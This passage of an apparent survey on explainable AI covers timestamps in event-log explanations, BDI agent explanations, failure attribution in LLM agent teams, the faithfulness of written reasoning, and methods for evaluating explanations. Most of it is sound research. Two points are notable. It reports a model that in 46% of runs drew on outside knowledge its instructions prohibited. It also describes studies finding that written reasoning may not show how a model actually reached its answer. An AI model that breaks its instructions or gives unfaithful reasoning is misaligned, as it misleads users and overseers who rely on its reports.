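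Participants rated GPT-4's explanation from 1 to 7 on 18 statements. Nine measured perceived fidelity, or whether the explanation was complete, was sound and gave the reasons for what happened. The other nine measured interpretability, or whether it was clear, compact and comprehensible. Fidelity here means truth to the event, such as the late pizza, not to a learned model. Six more statements measured curiosity and trust in the language model. The researchers chose the statements by having 15 judges sort 40 candidates by topic. Answers to the three statements on compactness were rather inconsistent with one another.

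| Case | Knowledge added for one group | Fidelity, without and with it | Interpretability, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pizzas | Order of activities | 3.86 and 4.44 | 4.16 and 3.98 |
| Slow fines | Causal links | 3.23 and 3.71 | 3.63 and 2.56 |
| Slow loan offers | Causal links | 3.62 and 4.05 | 3.25 and 3.31 |

Perceived fidelity rose in all three cases, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The only significant difference was the fall in interpretability for the parking fines. (One passage of the paper says that the other group received the causal links in this case, but that would contradict its conclusions.)

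Fahland and colleagues report significant effects on both qualities once they take trust and curiosity into account. But those tests assess the added knowledge, trust and curiosity together, and trust had a strong effect of its own, so they don't show that the knowledge helped. The study is better evidence that causal detail can make an account harder to follow than that it makes the account seem truer. Even the evidence that it makes an account harder to follow comes from a single pair of texts, one of which may just have been badly written.

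### Whether language models use the dates they are given

A language model that explains an event log also has to handle the times correctly. In November 2026, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Put the World Back*, published ten rules for checking this, in three groups:

- Causes precede their effects according to the timestamps, not just the order of the text, and the delay between them is plausible.
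- Dates carry meaning. The model finds the moment in question by its date, and the events it cites fit the dates they are supposed to explain.
- The model ties each change in the data to the event with the matching timestamp, and notices when times, order and values conflict.

The researchers used two existing tasks. In the basketball task, a model sees the plays of a game in order, with one missing, and a table of scores in which the missing row is marked. It must pick the missing play from four options. In the news task, it sees six to eight news summaries, a shuffled list of their times, and a series of numbers rating how friendly or hostile the reported events were. It must pick the true order of the events from four options. They then replaced the times with offsets (such as "133.5 hours after the first record"), removed them, or attached wrong ones.

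| Correct answers | Original times | Offsets | No times | Wrong times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, Sonnet 5 | 98% | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Basketball, GLM-5.3-Flash | 97% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| News, Sonnet 5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 59% |
| News, GLM-5.3-Flash | 52% | 40% | 12% | 32% |

The basketball results are weak evidence of whether models can use timestamps, because a model can find the answer from the order of the plays and the marked row. The news task does depend on times. Without them, GLM-5.3-Flash scored below the 25% expected from guessing, partly because it often gave no answer. But in 46% of runs with the original times, it based its decision on outside information about when the stories had really happened, which its instructions prohibited.

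GLM-5.3-Flash's reasoning flagged wrong times in 1% of the basketball runs and 36% of the news runs. It also flagged the times in 11% of the news runs where they were correct. These figures are approximate because other language models labelled the reasoning, and their labels agreed only moderately on this point.

The two tasks meaningfully test only three of the ten rules, and none of the three concerns cause and effect, so it is still unknown whether models check that a cause came before its effect. Anyone using a language model to explain an event log should first check the log for impossible times with ordinary software.

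### Actions explained by dated beliefs, goals and preferences

Some robots and software agents choose actions using an explicit program of goals and plans, which an explanation can draw on directly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for agents built on beliefs (stored facts), desires (goals) and intentions. Its explanations are sets of beliefs, desires and preferences, each with a time.

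In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee in three ways. Kitchen coffee is free but needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Better coffee is available in Ann's office if she is there. The shop has good coffee but charges for it. Suppose that at 9:00 Ann is out, both cards are available and the agent has money. It gets its own card at 9:00, goes to the kitchen at 9:02 and gets coffee at 9:04. Someone asks why it got its own card. The method starts at that action and works back up the tree of plans, collecting six factors:

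| Factor at 9:00 | Type | Why it is included |
|---|---|---|
| Get kitchen coffee | Desire | The action is part of this plan |
| The agent's own card is available | Belief | The action requires it |
| A staff card is available | Belief | Kitchen coffee requires one |
| Ann is not in her office | Belief | This rules out office coffee |
| Own card over a colleague's | Preference | Both cards were available |
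| Kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Preference | The agent could have paid |

If the person instead asks why the agent got its own card rather than a colleague's, the method drops the factors the two alternatives share. The two remaining factors are that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred it.

The filter works less well for other contrasts. If the person asks why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, the definition keeps all six factors, because the two plans diverge at the first choice. These include the preference between cards, which has nothing to do with the shop.

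The order of actions also helps shorten explanations. When someone asks about getting the coffee at 9:04, the method omits the fact that the agent was in the kitchen, because an earlier action in the plan had taken it there. For contrastive questions, it also omits what earlier actions required, on the assumption that the person accepts everything before the action they ask about.

Winikoff drops the times from the formulas for simplicity, but an explanation may need them. If Ann returns at 9:03, a person who asks at 9:04 can see her at her desk. "Ann is not in her office" would then look like a mistake, while "Ann was not in her office at 9:00" is still true and explains the choice.

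Across 1,000 randomly generated plan trees, the length of contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant even as full explanations grew beyond ten factors. Winikoff then tested both kinds on people, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. After exclusions there were 104 participants, who saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the two systems was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, between 3 and 3.2 with full ones, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. Trust did not differ statistically significantly between full explanations and none. But in two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who saw no explanation.

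People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, a robot flipped a pancake. The contrastive explanation covered only why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready. Winikoff suggests that people may have had an alternative other than tossing in mind. Some may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake now instead of later, which only the full explanation covered.

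### Explanation trees that reach back in time

Often the reason for a present state lies several steps back. Dhami and Kersting (2025), in *Causal Explanations Over Time*, follow such reasons through a causal graph, in which arrows show which variable affects which and whether the effect is positive or negative. A question must concern a value that is unusually high or low, such as why the health of an elderly man called Hans is below average this year. The method looks at each direct cause:

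| Direct cause | Hans compared with the average | Effect on health | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health last year | Low | Positive | "because" |
| Age | High | Negative | "because" |
| Nutrition | High | Positive | "despite" |

The explanation introduces a cause with "because" if it pushes health in the direction observed, and with "despite" if it pushes the other way. The method then explains each cause in the same way, for example why Hans's nutrition is good this year, building a tree that reaches further into the past. The user limits the tree's depth and can keep only the strongest causes.

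If the reasons stay the same from year to year, the method merges them into one sentence: Hans's health has been below average for two years, mostly because of his poor health the year before, and because of his age, despite good nutrition. If they change, it gives each year's reasons separately: his nutrition is good this year because of his age and his good nutrition last year, but last year it was good because of his age, despite poor nutrition the year before that.

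A tree can also run forward in time, from an action to its effects. Dhami and Kersting use this for a video game character who runs towards an enemy. The forward explanation includes the increased chance of a collision.

The explanations can only be as accurate as the graph. Dhami and Kersting learned the graphs for the game from 500 recorded rounds and assumed for the demonstration that these graphs were causal. Their method also assumes linear effects, and they didn't test the explanations on people. Winikoff's method has an advantage because it uses the plans that produced the action, while explanations from a graph learned from behaviour can include reasons that played no part in the agent's program.

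### Finding the step at which a team of AI agents went wrong

Teams of language-model agents usually have no plan tree to read. They leave a transcript, and when the team fails, someone has to work out where. Suppose a team reports the wrong revenue for a company:

| Step | What happened | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The research agent copied the figure for the wrong year | Origin |
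| 5 | The checking agent approved it without opening the source | A missed chance to prevent the failure |
| 8 | The writing agent remarked that the figures didn't fit | Recognition |
| 9 | The team submitted the wrong figure | Visible symptom |

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin, which is the earliest deviation that led to the failure, from the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps can avoid the failure, as with steps 2 and 5 here. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measures the delay between the root cause and the agent's recognition of its failure, which is six steps in this example. If an explanation includes only "it went wrong at step 5", the reader has to guess which of these it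 means.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked twelve language models to find the earliest mistake that caused an agent's run to fail. On short runs, which average 9 steps, the best model (GPT-5.6 Terra) found it in 33 of 63 cases (52%). On long runs, which average 29 steps, the best (Claude Opus 4.8) found it in 11 of 28 (39%). With so few runs, one or two can change the ranking, and newer models may do better. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), GPT-4o, a much older model, produced these failed runs, so today's agents may fail in different ways.

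Models are better at naming the agent at fault than the step where it went wrong. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of long runs but the right step in only 7%. If the research agent acted ten times, blaming it is a true but very incomplete explanation, because it doesn't identify which action was wrong.

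Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the failing step than they give in their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise the failing step. On short runs, the probe on the model Qwen 7B was right 48% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples and may have learned where in a run mistakes tend to occur. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) deliberately uses a step's position as a clue. It finds the failing step more accurately than methods based on language models and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them, but it produces no text, so a person still has to work out what was wrong with the step.

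All these scores depend on uncertain labels. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models labelled the root cause of 1,496 failed runs, and all three agreed on only 766. Human annotators also disagreed in a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) with 18 written solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

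*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) raises the more serious concern that a mistake that looks obvious in a transcript may have come too late to matter. The paper estimates an agent's chance of success at successive points in a run. If the chance falls from 70% to 10% between steps 6 and 7, the run was lost there, whatever the transcript looks like. A person with a software background identified a mistake in each of 23 failed runs. Only 2 of these mistakes fell in the interval where the chance of success collapsed, and 10 came after the point of no return. This was a small test with a single annotator, but Claude Opus 5.5 did no better.

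### Whether written steps follow the order of the computation

Even written reasoning with full coverage can be wrong about when the model reached its answer.

*CRAFT* (2026) points out that reasoning written before the answer can influence it, whereas LIME and SHAP explain an output that is already fixed. But the reasoning doesn't always do so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same.

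*MicroLens* (2026) looks for the answer inside a model before the model has written any reasoning. A language model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the end of the question cannot depend on what it writes afterwards. For one question put to Gemma-3-4B, a small model, "Canberra" was already the leading candidate at the question mark, by layer 25 of 34, before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. Someone reading that reasoning would assume that the model first identified the country and then looked for the capital. The early appearance of "Canberra" doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect, since the model may still have relied on them to settle on its answer.

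*Why2Speak* (2026) found a different pattern in a model that decides whether to act or abstain. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes could hardly predict the decision from the model's internal state. They scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, about the same as a classifier that used only text. At the end of the reasoning, the score rose to 0.976. The decision therefore seems to have formed late, although a probe at that point may partly be detecting what the model has just written.

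Models can differ in whether they reach an answer before or after writing out their reasoning, and the order can also vary by task. To test it for a particular kind of question, a developer can look for the answer before the reasoning starts, then corrupt a written step and check whether the answer changes.

### The moment at which someone gets the explanation

An explanation can put events in the right order and still be given at the wrong time. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) uses t_X for the time of the event and t_E for the time of the explanation. The explanation comes before the event if t_E < t_X, during it if t_E = t_X, and after it if t_E > t_X. In the paper's example, Bob repeatedly tries to order from a smart coffee machine and gives up. Later, his phone shows a message that the machine was being cleaned. The message is true, but it would have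 been more useful while he was still at the machine.

Fettke and colleagues recommend giving explanations before a process runs to validate models and justify decisions, during it to support human oversight, and afterwards for audits and debugging. In *AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (2022), Dumas, Fournier and colleagues want systems to explain past, current and anticipated states. Leue and colleagues would require systems to adapt the timing to the person, but they support this only with two imagined traffic scenarios.

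The term "post-hoc" can cause confusion about timing. In most research on explanations, it describes a method applied to a model's output, as opposed to a model that people can read directly. SHAP values for a credit score are post-hoc in this sense, but if a clerk sees them before deciding on a loan, they can still change the decision.

The coffee agent could likewise give the same reasons before or after it acts. If it says at 9:00 that it is going to the kitchen because Ann is out, a colleague can reply that she will be back in three minutes. If it gives that reason at 9:04, it can only explain a choice it has already carried out.

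## How the properties are assessed in practice

If an agent gives its reasons before it acts, a colleague can object, but only an experiment could show how often colleagues would. Such experiments take time and money, and researchers have cheaper options. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted the options into three levels, and this scheme is still among the most widely used.

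### Three levels of evaluation

- In application-grounded evaluation, experts do a real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without explanations while researchers count their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations that people wrote.
- In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Online workers might predict which applicants a loan model will refuse.
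- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. A computer scores the explanations with a functional metric, such as the number of features they name.

Tests with experts give the strongest evidence about a particular application. Tests with lay people suit more general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functional metrics most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that a type of explanation works. For example, if applicants have already shown that they understand short lists of reasons, a developer can use a computer to search for a shorter one. Without that earlier evidence, nobody knows whether the shorter list is better. Functional metrics can also be appropriate when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

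Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments for testing without people. Participants tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so they tend to underrate accurate explanations of models that behave unexpectedly. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test on people.

### Measures for each property

The table gives a typical measure of each property at each level.

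| Property | Functional metric | Lay people, simplified task | Experts or affected people, real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Change or remove the named features and run the model | Predict the model's output | No direct measure |
| Completeness | Check the sum, sufficiency or coverage | Predict outputs for new cases | Find defects that researchers planted in the model |
| Brevity | Count features or words | Accuracy under a time limit | Time needed for a good decision |
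| Stability | Compare explanations across similar inputs, repeated runs and retrained models | Apply an explanation to a similar case | Follow advice and see whether it survives an update |
| Plausibility | Compare with features that experts consider relevant | Ratings | Ratings |
| Situatedness | Simulated users | Answer the question a particular reader would have | Performance on the reader's own task |
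| Actionability | Estimated cost of the suggested change | Stated willingness to act | Share of people who act and benefit |
| Temporal order | Artificial tasks that depend on order | Predict the output after two events swap places | No accepted measure |

Some of these measures are much better established than others. Nauta and colleagues list six functional tests of fidelity but only two of context, their nearest equivalent to situatedness. They list one each for an explanation's format, its statements of certainty and the user's control over it. The row on temporal order relies on a few studies, such as the one in which students predicted a sentiment model's output.

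Two of the fidelity tests can quickly expose a worthless method. In one, researchers scramble the model's internal parameters and check whether the explanation changes. Some heatmaps look much like the output of a program that traces the edges of objects, which would produce the same picture for any model. A method that fails this test can't be faithful, but one that passes may still be wrong. In the other test, researchers train a model on artificial data with a known rule and check whether the explanations reveal that rule. This works only if the model learned the rule, which high accuracy makes likely but doesn't prove.

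### What researchers and practitioners do

Nauta and colleagues examined how 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 evaluated the explanation methods they introduced. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotes, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. Some quantitative evaluation was included in 58%, and a user study in 22%. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers. Reliance on anecdotes declined over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%. In 73 papers, the quantitative evaluation covered only one of the twelve properties, often coherence, which is another name for plausibility.

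Researchers have many metrics to choose from, with 41 groups of them in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues. At a 2025 seminar on evaluation, the philosopher Timo Speith reported nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, according to the seminar report *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly.

More recently, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed new methods, 56% claimed to test fidelity and 11% included user studies. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, then checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%, and it could be lower for the question about user studies than for the others. The figures are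 also based on what the papers claim, so some of the 56% may have tested fidelity badly.

The two surveys covered different conferences and counted in different ways, so the fall from 22% to 11% doesn't prove that user studies became rarer. Neither survey covered the main conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, nearly half of whom did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Describing a recent project, 15 said they had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Twelve had used quantitative metrics, and four had run user studies. Eight had either not evaluated fidelity or assumed it. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. People with good experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey,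 and some respondents could not have known whether the explanations that helped them were true.

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases and ended up with 274 papers on healthcare applications that looked relevant, but only 82 met their criteria. Of the rest, 84 had no user study, 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself, 19 used a simulated AI system, and 18 used participants without the necessary knowledge, such as people with no medical training judging predictions about breast cancer. The reviewers also note that most evaluations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance, so other properties get less attention.

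### Designing a user study

The most direct way to find out whether people understand a model is to have them predict what it will do. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. The explanation must not give away the answer, because someone who reads "refused because of a missed payment" can predict the refusal without understanding how the lender makes decisions.

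People who can predict a model may still fail to notice its mistakes, as with the overpriced apartment with three bathrooms. To test this, researchers have to include some mistakes. In one design from the seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues, medical experts see 20 images, three of which the model misclassifies. More mistakes could destroy the experts' trust and distort the other results. One group corrects the model without explanations so that researchers can tell whether the explanations help. Researchers should count correct and incorrect objections separately, because someone who accepts every output is right about 85% of the images but catches no mistakes. Rejecting every output would catch all three mistakes but also reject the 17 correct ones.

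A study of this kind can also show how people's decisions change. Participants first make their own decision, then see the model's output and decide again. They rely on the model appropriately if they switch to its answer when it is right and keep their own when it is wrong.

The best test of usefulness is whether people do their actual task better, but the comparison has to be fair. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of explaining a causal graph, a plain description and a story with characters. They generated both from the same list of facts and kept the difference in length below 10%, so that neither group of participants received more information. Their main outcome was how many of six questions participants answered correctly, and they reported ratings separately.

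Among 240 participants, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story in the main analysis, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. A second analysis of the same answers gave an odds ratio of 1.89 with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48, which is just statistically significant. Researchers should name the main analysis in advance so that they can't choose the one with the conclusion they prefer after seeing the results.

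### How much fidelity people need

Functional tests of fidelity are only useful to an explainee if higher scores lead to better understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and an invented classifier. Participants saw irregular curves that contained either a particular peak, which put them in class A, or a particular valley, which put them in class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size hid the relevant one, and a heatmap showed where to look. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then classified 20 more without it.

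| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% could have been due to chance. Baer and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold, because accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55% overlap. However, accuracy at 70% overlap was already close to that of guessing and could not fall much further, so a steady decline to that level would look much the same.

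Even when the heatmaps had perfect fidelity, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Like the mammogram heatmap, these heatmaps showed people where to look but not what to look for.

Because the study was artificial, Baer and colleagues could set the fidelity to exactly 85%, which nobody could have done with a real model. The healthcare reviewers exclude studies with simulated AI because a simulation can leave out the limitations of real systems. Both choices make sense, since Baer and colleagues wanted to isolate one cause and the reviewers wanted guidance for real systems.

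### Why satisfaction ratings mislead

Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% said they did. With 55% overlap, 37% still said so, although that group did little better than guessing. Across all groups, ratings of the explanations correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with prediction accuracy (at most 0.24). This second correlation was somewhat stronger in the group with correct heatmaps, mainly among people who predicted well. Ratings therefore gave the least information about the people who had not understood, whom a designer most needs to identify.

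Confidence can mislead in the same way. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets, among them credit applications and real financial transactions. They saw the model's score, sometimes with a chart of Shapley values and reasons in words, and decided whether each case was risky. The study compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in hidden features. Over 3,735 reviews, none of the versions made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made people more confident. A company that judged these explanations by its analysts' confidence would wrongly conclude that they improved decisions.

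Ratings are still useful because people who find an explanation confusing or unpleasant may not read it outside the laboratory, however much it would have taught them. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding, because comparing the two shows who is overconfident.

### Whether functional scores predict human benefit

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also compared functional scores with people's reactions to individual cases. Scores for fidelity and for how few features dominate an explanation did not reliably predict how clear people found it or how confident they were. None of the eight versions of Shapley values was best on every functional score. For instance, versions that concentrated on fewer features were more sensitive to small changes in the input. All eight are feature attributions in the same layout, so the study provides little evidence about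 whether functional scores could distinguish an attribution from another kind of explanation, such as a counterfactual.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that common automatic metrics correlated only weakly with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, and that the correlations varied between datasets. Combining metrics did not reliably improve predictions of people's ratings, and adding more sometimes made the predictions worse. The metrics might still predict understanding, since ratings are a poor guide to it, but these results don't settle that.

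Functional metrics for the same property can also disagree. In *DocXEval*, five of nine fidelity metrics ranked explanation methods very similarly, while two showed no correlation with any of the others. A researcher who used only one of those two could reach a different conclusion about which method is most faithful.

Functional metrics are still useful. A lender can check without any participants whether an income of 50,000 leads to approval, and applicants' satisfaction can't replace that check. But the evidence counts against inferring from a good functional score that an explanation helps people. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem which metrics predict success in which applications, and proposed a large table of real tasks and explanation methods to find out. The recent studies cover only a few combinations of task and method.

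### Language models as stand-in participants

Language models might take the place of participants when user studies are too expensive and functional metrics predict too little. *ConSim* (2025) uses them this way to test concept explanations on a scale that would be impractical with people, though it says they don't replace human studies. In the broadest test so far, *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published user studies and gave them to 14 language models. They then compared the models' ranking of the explanations with the human one using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

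| Human study | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| How likely people are to watch a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learning to predict blood alcohol limits | 0.71 |
| Classifying people by income with AI advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a medical model | 0.57 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

The average over all five was 0.65, which is encouraging, but three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with the human order, so a model that ranked them at random would seem to agree with people half the time. Results also varied by task. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly for learning and for AI advice but scored −0.50 for improving the medical model.

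The loan result is less useful to a lender than it seems. The original materials were unavailable, so the models rated different plans from the ones people had seen. The correlation of 0.51 measures how strongly the models' ratings favored plans with smaller changes. People in the original study moderately preferred such plans, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 might resemble them less than one with 0.51.

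Kenny and colleagues explain that a model's ranking of explanations should match the human one, even if every score is wrong, as long as the scores are wrong by similar amounts. In the blood alcohol study, people got 63.6% right with counterfactuals and 61.4% with causal explanations. If a model scores 10 points higher than people on both, the order stays the same. If it scores 10 points higher with counterfactuals and 13 points higher with causal explanations, the order reverses, to 73.6% and 74.4%. Models are therefore most reliable as stand-ins for people when the difference between explanations is large, which is also when a small study with people would detect it.

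Kenny and colleagues found that 100 answers are usually enough to settle a model's ranking, but that ranking can still differ from the human one, so collecting more answers doesn't solve the problem. More capable models may even be less useful as participants. In a text task that the researchers left out of their main results, the models did so well without explanations that explanations could hardly improve their accuracy.

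Other researchers are more sceptical. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that people and models gave notably different answers when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. Even a model trained on data from psychological experiments differed from people in this way. They conclude that researchers must check models against people for every new use. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that some models reproduced the direction of human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of effects. A developer could reasonably use language models to discard the weakest draft explanations, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough.

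### An assessment plan for the loan model

The toy lender wants to replace its refusal letter. Its purpose is to let refused applicants check the facts behind the decision and find a change that would get them a loan. The audience is applicants with no technical training, many of whom will read the letter once. The new letter for the 30-year-old applicant reads:

"We refused your application because your score was 8 and we require 10. We used your income (40,000), one missed payment (3 March) and your age (30). With an income of 50,000, we would have approved you. We would also have approved you without the missed payment, so please tell us by 30 June if that entry is wrong."

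The lender should start with the tests that need no participants, because there is no point asking whether people understand a false letter. It should also set the pass marks before it sees any results. The ones below are examples, because each lender has to decide how many mistakes it can accept.

| Property | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Enter each suggested change for 300 refused applicants and run the model | All 300 get the stated result |
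| Completeness (names every feature the model uses) | Change each field that the letter doesn't mention, such as the postcode | The score never changes |
| Sensitivity to the model | Add the postcode to a copy of the model and generate the letters again | The new letters mention the postcode |
| Consistency | Generate every letter twice | The letters are identical |
| Stability under retraining | Train 20 models on resampled data and enter the suggested incomes | At least 95% still lead to approval |
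| Brevity | Count the words | At most 100 |
| Temporal order | Compare the date of each missed payment with the record | All dates match |

The letter has to pass every test, because averaging the results would let brevity offset a false statement. If the letter fails the retraining test, the lender can promise to honour the stated income for a year. The test of dates is enough for now because the toy model doesn't use the date of a missed payment. If a later version gives recent payments more weight, the lender will also have to test the effect of changing the dates.

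Next, lay people compare the new letter with the old one. Each participant reads a letter to an invented applicant and predicts the lender's decision in 20 altered cases, half of them approvals. Each case should change only one fact, because the letter doesn't explain how changes combine. For example, a case might raise the income to 47,000, which is still too low. Participants also compare 20 letters with the applicants' records, and three of the letters list somebody else's missed payment.

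To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d percentage points with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (2.49 × SD / d)²

people, where SD is the standard deviation of individual scores. Baer and colleagues planned for an SD of 17.3 points, but the group with fully correct heatmaps had one of 23.7. With the larger figure and a difference of 10 points, the lender needs 70 people per group.

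The new letter passes if people predict at least 80% of cases correctly and do significantly better than with the old letter. They should also catch at least 80% of the wrong entries and query no more than 10% of the correct letters. The lender can ask people how satisfied they are, but the answers don't count towards a pass.

The same experiment can help decide how much to leave out. Suppose a third group reads a version without the sentence saying that the missed payment was decisive. The lender should decide on the largest loss it would accept, say 10 points, which means two more mistakes in 20 cases. Finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that the sentence is unnecessary, because the study might be too small to detect one. With 70 people per group and an SD of 23.7, the margin of error is about 6.6 points. If the shorter version does 3 points worse, the loss is unlikely to exceed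 9.6 points, so the lender can use that version. If it does 4 points worse, the loss could be 10.6 points, so the sentence should stay.

Finally, the lender sends the old or the new letter to real refused applicants at random and follows them for a year. Both letters must be true and lawful. Kenny and colleagues suggest a measure of actionability that fits this stage:

actionability = average of (follows the advice × benefit from following it)

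The first term is 1 for people who follow the advice and 0 for everyone else. If the benefit is 1 for getting the loan and 0 otherwise, the result is the share of all refused applicants who follow the advice and get the loan. Suppose 80 of 200 people act on the old letter and 40 of them get a loan, while 60 of 200 act on the new letter and 54 of them get one. More people act on the old letter, but the new one scores higher, 0.27 against 0.20.

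With 200 people per group, a difference of 7 points could be due to chance, and detecting it reliably would take about 450 per group. The lender should also check whether the newly approved applicants repay their loans, since some may have raised their scores without improving their finances. If many people follow the new letter and are refused again, the lender should first check whether it has changed the model since sending the letter.
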